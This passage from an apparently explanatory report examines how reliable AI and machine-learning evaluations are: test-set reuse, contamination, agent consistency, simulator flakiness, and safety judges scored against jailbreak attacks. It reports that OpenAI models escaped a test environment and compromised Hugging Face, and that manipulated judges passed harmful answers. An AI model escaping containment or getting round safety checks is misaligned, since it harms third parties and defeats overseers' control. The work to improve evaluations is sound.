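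The error in the best score is then at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if the developer is trying to mislead. By the formula in the proof, 100 submissions require about 280,000 test items to keep that error within five points with 95% confidence. This is far fewer than Thresholdout needs, but the Ladder guarantees less, because it estimates only the best score. It may also fail to report small real improvements.

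Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The rankings hardly changed. Since the competition had seen little overfitting, this mainly shows that the Ladder does honest entrants little harm. The evidence that it protects a test set comes from the proof and from a simulated voting attack, which gained little against it. A developer can weaken this protection by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A certifier could face the same problem with a manufacturer that submits through several subsidiaries.

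### Approving updates to medical devices

A regulator can go further and reveal only whether it approves a new version. This matters for medical devices because manufacturers want to update them repeatedly and good patient test data are scarce. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that manufacturers submit in advance for such updates.

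One approval or refusal reveals very little, but a series of them can still mislead. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues from universities and the FDA simulated a developer who proposed 50 updates to a model that was already as good as possible, so every change made it worse. The regulator tested all the updates on the same 100 cases, each time accepting a 10% chance of a wrong approval. It approved at least one worse model in 75% of simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

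A Bonferroni correction prevents this but is very strict. The developer's next update can depend on which earlier ones were approved, so 15 updates create 32,767 possible tests. Dividing a 10% error allowance equally among them leaves 0.0003% for each. Feng and colleagues make better use of the allowance by passing an approved update's share on to later tests. Their most powerful method also requires the developer to specify in advance the updates it would make if it never saw any test results. The closer the real updates stay to that plan, the smaller the correction.

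In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly useful updates, the plain correction approved an average of two of the 15 updates, and the method with the advance plan approved 5.5. In the earlier simulation, all the corrected methods kept the chance of approving any worse model to 10%. This scheme is probably the most practical for certification, since a certifier has to announce a pass or fail anyway. But a developer who learns only that an update failed has little information to help fix it.

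### What rebuilt test sets showed

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same public test sets for almost a decade, and many suspected that the scores were inflated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new versions of two of the test sets. They took 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%.

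The models ranked in almost the same order on the new images as on the old ones. Each point of improvement on the old test sets corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop in accuracy, the newest models should have gained the least on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting was an unlikely explanation, although they could not rule out a form that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

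They suspected that the new images were slightly harder. To test this, they built three ImageNet versions from the same pool of correctly labelled images, varying only how readily paid workers had picked each image as an example of its class. Compared with the original set, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on one version and 3.2 on another, but rose by 2.1 on the version with the most readily picked images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later measured the workers' choices again and corrected a statistical bias in how the new set matched the old one (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). This left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Overfitting could account for some of that remainder, but not for most of the drop.

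This is reassuring for someone choosing the best of several models, but much less so for a certifier. If the requirement had been 75% accuracy, the best ImageNet model would have passed on the old images and failed on the new ones. The results also come from large test sets and a whole research field, so they are weak evidence about one company that repeatedly tests against a fixed threshold on 1,000 images.

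### Test items in the training data

A test set can also lose its value without any feedback. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, which may include published test questions and their answers. This is called contamination. If 400 of the detector's 1,000 test images were in its training data and it has memorised them, a true miss rate of 2.5% would be measured as 1.5%. As with the all-dry test images, a larger set with the same flaw would not correct this.

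The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that training on a test's format, and not just its contents, may raise scores. NIST gives contamination as a reason for its new testing programme. Neither estimates the size of the inflation, so their argument for protecting test items is based on how leaks work rather than on a measured effect. Comparing scores on old and new items can help measure the inflation, but the new items may be harder, as the rebuilt image sets show.

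Answers can also leak during the test. The Network warns that solution files may be left in the test environment and recommends cutting off internet access unless the task needs it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the incident increased calls for test environments that give models fewer opportunities to manipulate or memorise test data.

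### Fresh, sealed and divided test data

Using fresh data for every test deals with both overfitting and past leaks, and the FDA prefers it for software that marks possible disease on medical scans. But collecting and labelling new scans is expensive, so the FDA's non-binding guidance, *Computer-assisted detection devices applied to radiology images and radiology device data* (2022), also sets conditions for reuse. It recommends that manufacturers draw test cases at random from a growing pool, retire outdated ones, and set a small, fixed limit on how often they use each case. Only the assessment team should have access to the cases, and it should log every use. The FDA also asks for separate results on reused and new cases, since a better score on the reused ones may mean the software was tuned to them.

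Under that guidance, the assessment team may still work for the manufacturer. In NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, an outside body holds the test data instead. Data providers contribute unpublished data sets and a task to perform on them, and developers volunteer models for testing (NIST, 2026). AITE began with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety, all using models that interpret images. According to PYMNTS, NIST cautions that results on so few tests may not predict performance elsewhere, and that publishing them is not a government endorsement.

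Sealed test data prevent contamination only while the developer cannot see the items, and a tester who sends questions to a model on the developer's own servers also gives them to the developer. Sealing also does not prevent adaptive overfitting. NIST plans a public leaderboard with scores, and its road map sets no limit on resubmissions, so a developer could in principle use the scores to tune a model to the test images without seeing them. A sealed test for certification would also need to limit submissions or feedback.

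Evaluators can overfit too, when they adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from a language model. The Network's guidance, also from July 2026, suggests dividing the items into three sets: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. Evaluators should not look at the final set while tuning. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they leave rather little data for a safety verdict. If testers kept only 250 of the 1,000 road images for the final test, the strict rule would allow one miss, and the adequate detector with a 1.5% miss rate would pass 11% of the time instead of 27%. The split also doesn't protect against overfitting once a developer sees the final score and comes back with a new version.

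All these schemes depend on some secrecy, which makes mistakes in the test harder to find. The Network recommends both keeping items private and inspecting them by hand where possible, but outsiders can't inspect private items. The ImageNet work is a good argument for openness. Recht and colleagues could rebuild the test because its creators had documented their process, and Engstrom and colleagues could then find a bias in the rebuilt version. A certifier could keep much of that benefit by publishing its collection methods, labelling instructions and grading rules, releasing items as it retires them, and letting independent reviewers see the items still in use in confidence. Developers still couldn't dispute an item's reference answer until the item was retired.

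## Experiments that repeat an evaluation unchanged

An evaluator can run the same test again with the same system, items, settings and grader. If the verdict changes, something nobody meant to change is affecting it. In the simplest version of this check, one team repeats its own test. AI agents are a good place to start because their results vary a lot.

### Running each task five times

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An early version of the study covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The final version covers 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and a subset of 165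 questions from GAIA. The GAIA questions require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The τ-bench tasks simulate airline customers who want to change a booking or get a refund. The team left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

The main measure of repeatability is outcome consistency. For each task, the team takes *p*, the share of the five attempts that succeed, and calculates (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if all five attempts end the same way, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent's outcome consistency is the average over all tasks.

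That scale is hard to interpret, but with five runs it converts into something simpler. The share of pairs of runs that disagree about a task is 0.625 × (1 − consistency). The 12 agents listed in Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* have outcome consistency between 0.52 and 0.72, so two runs of the same agent disagree on 17.5% to 30% of the tasks. (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, gave a wider range of 30% to 75%, but that was before readers found a mistake in the calculation.)

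An accuracy score doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time the evaluation is repeated. Two agents could each complete 80 of 100 tasks on average, even if agent A always fails the same 20 tasks and agent B has an 80% chance of completing each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average tasks completed per run | 80 | 80 |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 80 | about 33 |
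| Tasks completed in at least one of five runs | 80 | nearly 100 |
| Chance of passing a test that requires 78 | 100% | 74% |

If the 20 tasks that agent A fails have something in common, such as group bookings, the operator can send them to a person and let agent A do the rest. Nobody can do that for agent B, because its next failure could come on any task. Agent A may be worse for the customer, though, because trying again won't help someone with a group booking. Real agents also differ in this way. One agent in the GAIA results has 34.7% accuracy and a consistency of 0.70, while another has 37.8% and 0.52. Between two runs, the first agent's result changes on about 31 of the 165 tasks and the second's on about 50.

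A high consistency score doesn't mean that an agent performs well. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 completes 79.5% of tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.83, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5*. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives that much older model a completion rate of only 20.5% and a consistency of 0.76, which is nearly as high because the model mostly fails.

The team also compared the actions agents took in each run, measuring how often each type appeared and how many changes would turn one run's sequence into another's. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. This matters to an auditor who reads the log of one successful run, because the agent may succeed in another way next time, with different opportunities to do harm. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they know more ways to solve a task.

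Over about two years of model releases, agents' accuracy rose steadily while their overall reliability improved only a little. Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness to faults and rephrased instructions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective, and that reliability could be improving quickly even if accuracy is improving faster. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years, but the researchers doubt this will happen because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

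Some of the variation probably comes from the tests rather than the agents. GAIA agents search the live web, which changes between runs, and a simulated user plays the customers in τ-bench. The team set temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero wherever it could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran on their defaults. Their results may therefore include variation from random sampling that the other models' results exclude, which makes the comparison between older and newer models less reliable than it looks.

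### Why results change at temperature zero

A language model often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where it always picks the word with the highest score. The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. BF16, a number format that many language models use, has about this much precision. When two candidate words have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

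Rounding would not make outputs vary if the computer always added the numbers in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, for why the order changes. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The batch size depends on how many people are using the server. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes the company's conclusion that this varying load is the primary reason nearly all hosted language models give varying outputs. A safety test could therefore give a different result at a busy time of day, even with the same model and questions.

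Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, at temperature zero with BF16, outputs changed significantly with batch size, number of processors and processor version. Two laboratories could run the same weights with the same settings and get different scores because one had newer machines. Like Miller, the paper recommends leaving the randomness on and averaging several runs when evaluators have enough computing power.

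Engineers can remove much of this variation with software that gives each request the same result whatever else is in the batch, which makes a failure much easier to reproduce and investigate. But the two words still have nearly equal scores, so although the model will make the same choice every time in the test, it may make the other after release if it runs on a busy server without that software. A certifier could require the deployed system to run exactly as it did in the test. Otherwise, the evaluation needs to include runs under realistic load.

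### Grading the same answers ten times

A grader can also give the same answers different grades when it is run again. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 39 language models for use in German public administration and then tested its own evaluation. The judge, GPT-4o mini with temperature zero and a fixed random seed, graded 200 items for each task ten times each.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 wide for factual correctness, 0.011 for matching the right topics and 0.014 for faithfulness to the source text. The widest, for noise sensitivity, was 0.021. These intervals are narrow, but the gaps between models next to each other in the ranking are also small, and Dalerci and colleagues advise readers to treat the ranking as broad tiers. If a certifier required a faithfulness score of 0.85, a system within about 0.007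 of that figure could pass or fail depending on when someone graded its answers.

The choice of test items matters more than regrading. For question answering, the typical interval due to the choice of items was 0.028 wide, about three times the interval from regrading for factual correctness. An evaluator who can afford only one improvement would probably benefit more from adding questions than from repeating the grading.

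That advice applies to averages. The scores of individual answers varied more, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 across the ten gradings. Most of this variation cancels out over 200 answers, but not when the verdict depends on one answer. Suppose a hospital's chatbot fails its evaluation if it reveals even one patient's record. If the judge detects the disclosure in only seven gradings out of ten, a single grading passes the chatbot 30% of the time. Under such a rule, evaluators have to grade the doubtful answers several times or have a person read them.

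Regrading with the same judge also can't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. When the team compared three judges from different companies, the judges' scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much as one judge's repeated scores. A narrow interval from ten gradings by one judge is therefore very weak evidence that another competent grader would agree.

### Simulators with different outcomes for the same scenario

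*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, between runs of the same test from the same starting conditions. The runs varied even though the tester of a simulated drive controls the road, the weather and the starting position of every vehicle.

Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the test or the system. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a rate of only 1% to 5%, depending on what counted as a failed test. The two figures come from different experiments,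 so they can't be compared directly, but even the lower one is a concern for a safety test.

Some of the causes of different results between identical runs are in the simulator, including bugs, rendering software, physics calculations, and parallel processes that finish in a different order each time. The scene itself may also differ. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that the CARLA simulator doesn't record how many pedestrians and vehicles it actually created. A tester may request 20 pedestrians in each of two runs, get 20 in the first and 17 in the second, and have no record of the difference to help explain why the car did better the second time.

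In other cases the system under test causes the results to vary. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a program that assigns elevators to waiting passengers. The building simulation is fully repeatable, but the program searches for good assignments partly at random, so it may send a different elevator each time. Such differences can grow because each action changes what the system must respond to next. For example, if a car brakes slightly later, its next image shows a pedestrian from a different angle, and the car may react differently again.

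Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in 10% of the runs of a scenario. The car has a 90% chance of passing a single run, but 20 runs have an 88% chance of producing at least one collision. When a software test fails intermittently, programmers often rerun it and accept a later pass. That is reasonable for office software, but if a tester allowed two reruns here, they would record a failure only 0.1% of the time, because the car would have to hit the pedestrian in all three runs.

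Discarding flaky scenarios isn't safe either. The 2022 study left them out of its data set, which makes sense for a project training a program to select tests. In a safety evaluation, though, a scenario whose outcome varies may well be one where the car only just avoids a crash, which would make it one of the most informative in the set. A tester could instead report how often the car crashes in each scenario and set a limit on that rate.

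Repeating an evaluation takes a lot of computing. The CARLA scenarios in the causal-inference study took about 13 minutes each on average, and the longest took more than two hours. At that average, running 1,000 scenarios 20 times each would take one machine six months. Using more machines would shorten the wait, as would concentrating the repeats on scenarios where the car nearly hits something.

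*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each scenario in more than one simulator and gives priority to the results that match. This is a good way to decide which failures to investigate first, but the others should not be dismissed, since a collision that occurs in only one simulator may be the realistic result. Matching results can also be wrong, for example when both simulators make a wet road less slippery than it is.

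### Training the same system again

All these repetitions use the same trained system. A developer can also train a different network with the same data and code by changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, did this for systems that recognise objects, read medical images and process language. The resulting networks had almost the same scores on held-out test data, but their scores differed much more on stress tests, such as corrupted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

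D'Amour and colleagues call such training underspecified, because the data and the test score don't determine which of many equally high-scoring networks the developer will get. For example, two copies of the obstacle detector could both miss 1.5% of obstacles on sunny roads, even though one finds them mainly by their outlines and the other mainly by their shadows. No test on sunny images would distinguish the two copies, but the second would miss more obstacles on an overcast day, when shadows are faint.

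Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, found that repeated training runs on two standard image collections gave networks with noticeably different test scores, but that these differences mostly came from the particular images in the test set. The networks were about equally good on the wider population from which those images were drawn. Retraining with a new random seed is therefore unlikely to do much harm in conditions that the test covers well, but it could do more in conditions that the test covers thinly or leaves out.

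When a maker retrains a system after approval, the new version can behave differently in rain even if it matches the approved version's score and comes from the same data and code. The schemes for approving updates to medical devices compare versions on a shared test set, so they would not detect such a difference if that set contained few difficult cases. The tester also has to repeat the stress tests, because the approved version's results are little evidence of how the new version will behave.

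A maker might prefer to certify the training process once, so that every network it produces counts as approved. To support that, the maker would have to train several copies and run the stress tests on each one. Even if all ten of ten copies passed, the result would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 26% of future copies would fail. When a large model is very expensive to train, even ten copies are unaffordable, so the only realistic option is to test each version before release.

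### Different laboratories and the same test

Other laboratories repeat a team's test because a team that repeats its own test also repeats its own mistakes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began joint testing exercises in November 2024. In the first, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested how well Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered academic questions, worked in several languages and kept to a supplied text. The main lesson was that results could be affected by small differences in method and by the techniques hosts use to run a model more efficiently.

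In a second exercise, in early 2025, participants from more countries tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. They found they still needed people to check the automated grading. In a third, published in July 2025, the participants tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity skills. They had to agree on settings that hardly come up with a chatbot, such as how many attempts an agent gets at each task.

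These exercises have helped to develop common methods, but they reveal little about how much laboratories disagree. If a model's safeguards look weaker in one language than in another, the reason may be the model, the translation or the people who graded the answers. To separate these causes, several laboratories would have to test one frozen model on the same items under the same written instructions, several times each. If each laboratory's own results stayed within one percentage point but the laboratories differed from each other by five, they would know to look for a difference in equipment or practice.

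Other fields do this routinely. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, requires competent staff, suitable equipment, methods that the laboratory has shown to work, and an estimate of measurement uncertainty, among other things. The laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where a suitable comparison exists. An accreditation body assesses the laboratory against the standard and accredits it for a listed set of tests.

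One such comparison is proficiency testing. An organiser sends portions of the same material, such as water containing a little lead, to many laboratories and compares their answers. A common score is

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / σ

where the assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer and σ is a standard deviation that the organiser sets for the comparison. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, while one beyond −3 or 3 means that the laboratory should find out what went wrong.

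The Network's exercises are meant to improve methods and don't score participants against an assigned value. Accreditation alone doesn't show that a laboratory is competent to test AI. A laboratory with an excellent record in electrical safety may have no accreditation for testing chatbots, so anyone relying on its report should check that its list of accredited tests includes the one in question.

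Proficiency testing would also be harder to organise for AI than for water. A hosted model may change between one laboratory's test and the next, and each additional laboratory that receives the test items increases the risk that they leak. Using a model with published weights on specified hardware would solve the problem of changing models. To deal with leaks, the organiser might have to write new items for each round.

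Even a well-organised comparison can miss an error that all the laboratories share. Organisers sometimes take the assigned value from the participants' own results, so laboratories that make the same mistake can all get good scores. For example, almost half of τ-bench's airline tasks were affected by errors, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Many laboratories could have run the original 50 tasks, agreed closely, and all failed the same agents for correct work. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly but their consistency didn't reliably improve, so a low consistency score would not have exposed the wrong answers.

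## Experiments that change one part of an evaluation

A researcher can look for errors that every laboratory running a test would share by keeping the system fixed, changing one part of the evaluation and checking whether the verdict changes. Suppose the obstacle detector's grader accepts a reported position within 50 centimetres of the marked one. If the researcher regrades the same outputs with a limit of 60 centimetres and the miss rate drops from 2.3% to 1.7%, the verdict depends on the limit.

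A good experiment includes some changes that should leave the verdict the same and some that should reverse it. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that program video games, checks each task's grader this way before accepting the task. The grader must pass a correct program and a second program that does the same thing in a different way, and it must fail a program with common mistakes. A grader that rejects the second program is testing how the code is written rather than what it does. The faulty program catches a grader that passes everything. Of roughly 200 ideas for tasks, 122 got through construction and these checks, and human reviewers accepted 72.

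Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that safety evaluations of language models are not robust. They find noise or bias at all three stages of an evaluation: the choice of harmful requests, the attack meant to make the model comply, and the generation and grading of its answers.

### Test items and reference answers

Most public sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 items. Researchers often use a subset, sometimes as few as 40 requests, and many don't document how they chose it. If a model complies with 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true compliance rate runs from 42% to 58%. The requests are mostly short, repetitive and in English. Some are about drugs that are legal in certain countries, so a model that answers them may be following its developer's policy.

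Beyer and colleagues want larger sets of requests, with a small fixed subset of each for quick experiments and the full set used for any important claim. They accept that small sets are sometimes useful, since 50 requests are enough to show that an attack works if it nearly always succeeds.

Reference answers can be a bigger problem than sample size. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) audited the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found 25 faulty. Nine had reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. An earlier audit, which they did not know about at first, had found 24 faulty tasks. When they removed the 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so agents must have completed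 fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks in all five runs, on average.

The audit started with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which better agents did relatively badly. People then checked each suspect task, so the team did not remove tasks just for being hard. But this approach is much better at finding tasks where correct work fails than tasks where incorrect work passes, and the second kind is worse for a safety certificate.

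Other reviews also mostly found unfair failures. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers checked 58 verdicts on programming tasks and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts were fails, on tasks whose descriptions left out details of the expected solution. *NatureBench* (2026), which asks agents to match published scientific results, had flaws that could cause unfair passes as well as unfair failures, including leaked answers and metrics that rewarded shortcuts. Some became apparent only when an agent tried the tasks. *NatureBench* dropped 45 tasks, repaired 17 and kept 90. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a manual review of all 580 tasks found 101 that needed correction.

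Wrong reference answers particularly distort calibration results, which show whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on each of 100 tasks and gets 90 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the reference answers to 20 tasks are wrong, the grader will reject about 18 of the agent's correct answers, making it appear right about 72% of the time and overconfident by about 18 points. Princeton University researchers found this effect in τ-bench. When they used only the verified tasks, measures of how well agents predicted their own success improved for almost every agent. An operator who wants an agent to pass uncertain cases to a person could reject a good agent because of such errors.

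### Run settings and the wording of prompts

Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack against one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in several ways to show the effect of settings. The five set-ups below are all reasonable choices and include a system message, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation.

| Set-up | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Message format recommended by Meta, strict limits on the attack's characters, 16-bit weights | 77% |
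| Same, with the message format from a popular software library | 85% |
| Same as first, with a common attack program's character limits | 78% |
| Same as first, with a wider range of characters allowed | 73% |
| Same as first, with 8-bit weights | 71% |

A very lax safety limit of 75% would pass the model under two of these set-ups and fail it under three. The table also shows why a researcher should change one thing at a time. Beyer and colleagues report that the 8-bit model has a 14% lower success rate, which is consistent with a comparison to the 85% set-up, but that set-up also uses a different message format. Compared with the first set-up, which differs only in the weights, the drop is six points, and some of that may be chance.

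A model will appear safer if the evaluator allows fewer attempts at an attack, so Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same level of effort or the same success rate. Like Miller, they object to testing with the model's randomness turned off, because a model that gives a harmful answer 5% of the time in ordinary use may never give one in such a test. They recommend sampling several answers under realistic settings and judging each one.

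Rewording a task can change the result even when the meaning stays the same. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service that timed out, but failed when someone phrased the same instruction differently. A test with one wording per task therefore provides little evidence of how an agent will perform for customers who use other wordings. Evaluators can write several versions of each task and treat the wording as another source of variation, provided that people confirm the versions mean the same thing.

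### Safety judges and the style of an answer

Two answers with the same harmful content should get the same grade whatever their style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this on four AI judges built for safety work. They took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People who hadn't seen the original labels then labelled the new versions. Their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly affected which answers were harmful.

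| Judge | Harmful answers missed: original | Rewritten as stories | False alarms: original | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The HarmBench judge missed 6 of the 50 harmful answers in their original form and 18 when the same answers were rewritten as stories. LLaMA Guard's results changed by only one to three answers, which may be chance. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. A chatbot that tends to tell stories could therefore look safer than one that gives the same dangerous advice as a list. Deliberate manipulation can do much more damage. Eiras and colleagues used it to get some judges to pass every harmful answer.

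Other judges compare two answers and choose the safer one. A certifier might use such a judge to check that an update has not made a chatbot less safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 general-purpose models in this role. In one test, each judge compared an answer with the same answer with an apology added at the start. An apology followed by full compliance is no safer than compliance alone, so the right verdict was a tie. Most judges preferred the version with the apology, GPT-4 Turbo by a margin of 97 percentage points, but Command R preferred the version without it by 49 points.

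That test exaggerates the practical effect, because the judges had no other basis for choosing. When they compared answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Changing the order of the two answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points, but an evaluator can cancel much of it by judging each pair in both orders. Making an answer longer without changing its meaning had little effect, contrary to a common belief about AI judges.

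The judges agreed with human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. Larger models generally agreed more often but weren't consistently harder to mislead. A judge can agree with people by relying on the wrong cue, such as the presence of an apology when most safe answers in the labelled set contain one.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, in which several judges vote. The best jury had three members, chosen partly because some of their biases pointed in opposite directions. It was clearly more robust than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected it. They chose its members using the same kind of results they then used to assess it, so its advantage may be smaller on new data.

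### Judges under attack conditions

Developers usually validate a safety judge on ordinary answers, but evaluators then use it on answers produced by attacks, which can look very different. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four models, using 100 harmful requests, and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. It then compared four judges with the human labels on a balanced set of 2,746 answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

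The results depended on the combination of attack and model. When the team sent undisguised harmful requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. A researcher who changes only the attack, or only the model, can miss such interactions.

The "coin flip" comparison applies only to answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, because the team labelled no others. This leaves out plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. Suppose a model gives 950 plain refusals and 50 answers that are hard to classify. A judge that gets every refusal right and guesses on the rest is right 97.5% of the time overall, but only half the time on the hard answers. Leaving out the refusals may therefore explain much of the gap between these results and the high agreement in earlier studies. The result still matters because the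 flagged answers determine the reported success rate, and people rated only about 22% of them as harmful.

The human labels also measure whether the model complied, regardless of whether its instructions would work in practice. A judge that looks for usable instructions would disagree with some of those labels even if it assessed usability correctly.

A false alarm becomes more likely when an attack gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers, and the evaluator may record a success for an attack that failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. In one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest became the weakest after the correction. The correction is useful for comparing attacks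 but riskier for certifying a model. It removes false alarms without adding back the harmful answers that the judge missed, so it can make a model look safer than it is.

The team also kept only the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raised average accuracy from under 60% to 70%. A certifier who did this would get more accurate grades but might drop the subtle harms that most need testing. On several requests, nearly all the judges agreed with one another but disagreed with people, so agreement among judges does not guarantee that they are right.

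Beyer and colleagues found similar problems on a larger scale. They had two judges grade more than five million answers, and the resulting attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. They recommend reporting results from several judges and having people check about 100 answers for each new attack or defence.

### Judges that ignore a changed policy

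Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found judges whose verdicts change too little, whereas the preceding studies treat a changed verdict as the problem. They gave 13 judges a safety policy and then altered it. One altered version declared any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another counted even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On 779 requests in four languages, following the new policies would have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

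Removing the policy hardly affected the judges' accuracy, which suggests that they were mostly applying the idea of safety they had learnt in training. They could follow the new rules, because when the researchers asked them to sort requests into classes 1 and 2 under the same definitions, without mentioning safety, they changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most judges also perfectly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe.

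Judges made better use of new facts than of new definitions. On 194 requests that mentioned recent slang or events, a short explanation raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm.

A judge's verdicts can be consistent because they don't depend on its instructions. If a hospital forbids its chatbot to give any dosage advice, such a judge may pass answers that break the rule because they would be acceptable from a general chatbot. An evaluator can check for this by changing the policy and counting how many of the verdicts that should change actually do.

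### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

If people have measured a judge's error rates, an evaluator can correct its results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the standard formula, which dates from 1978. In plain terms,

failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

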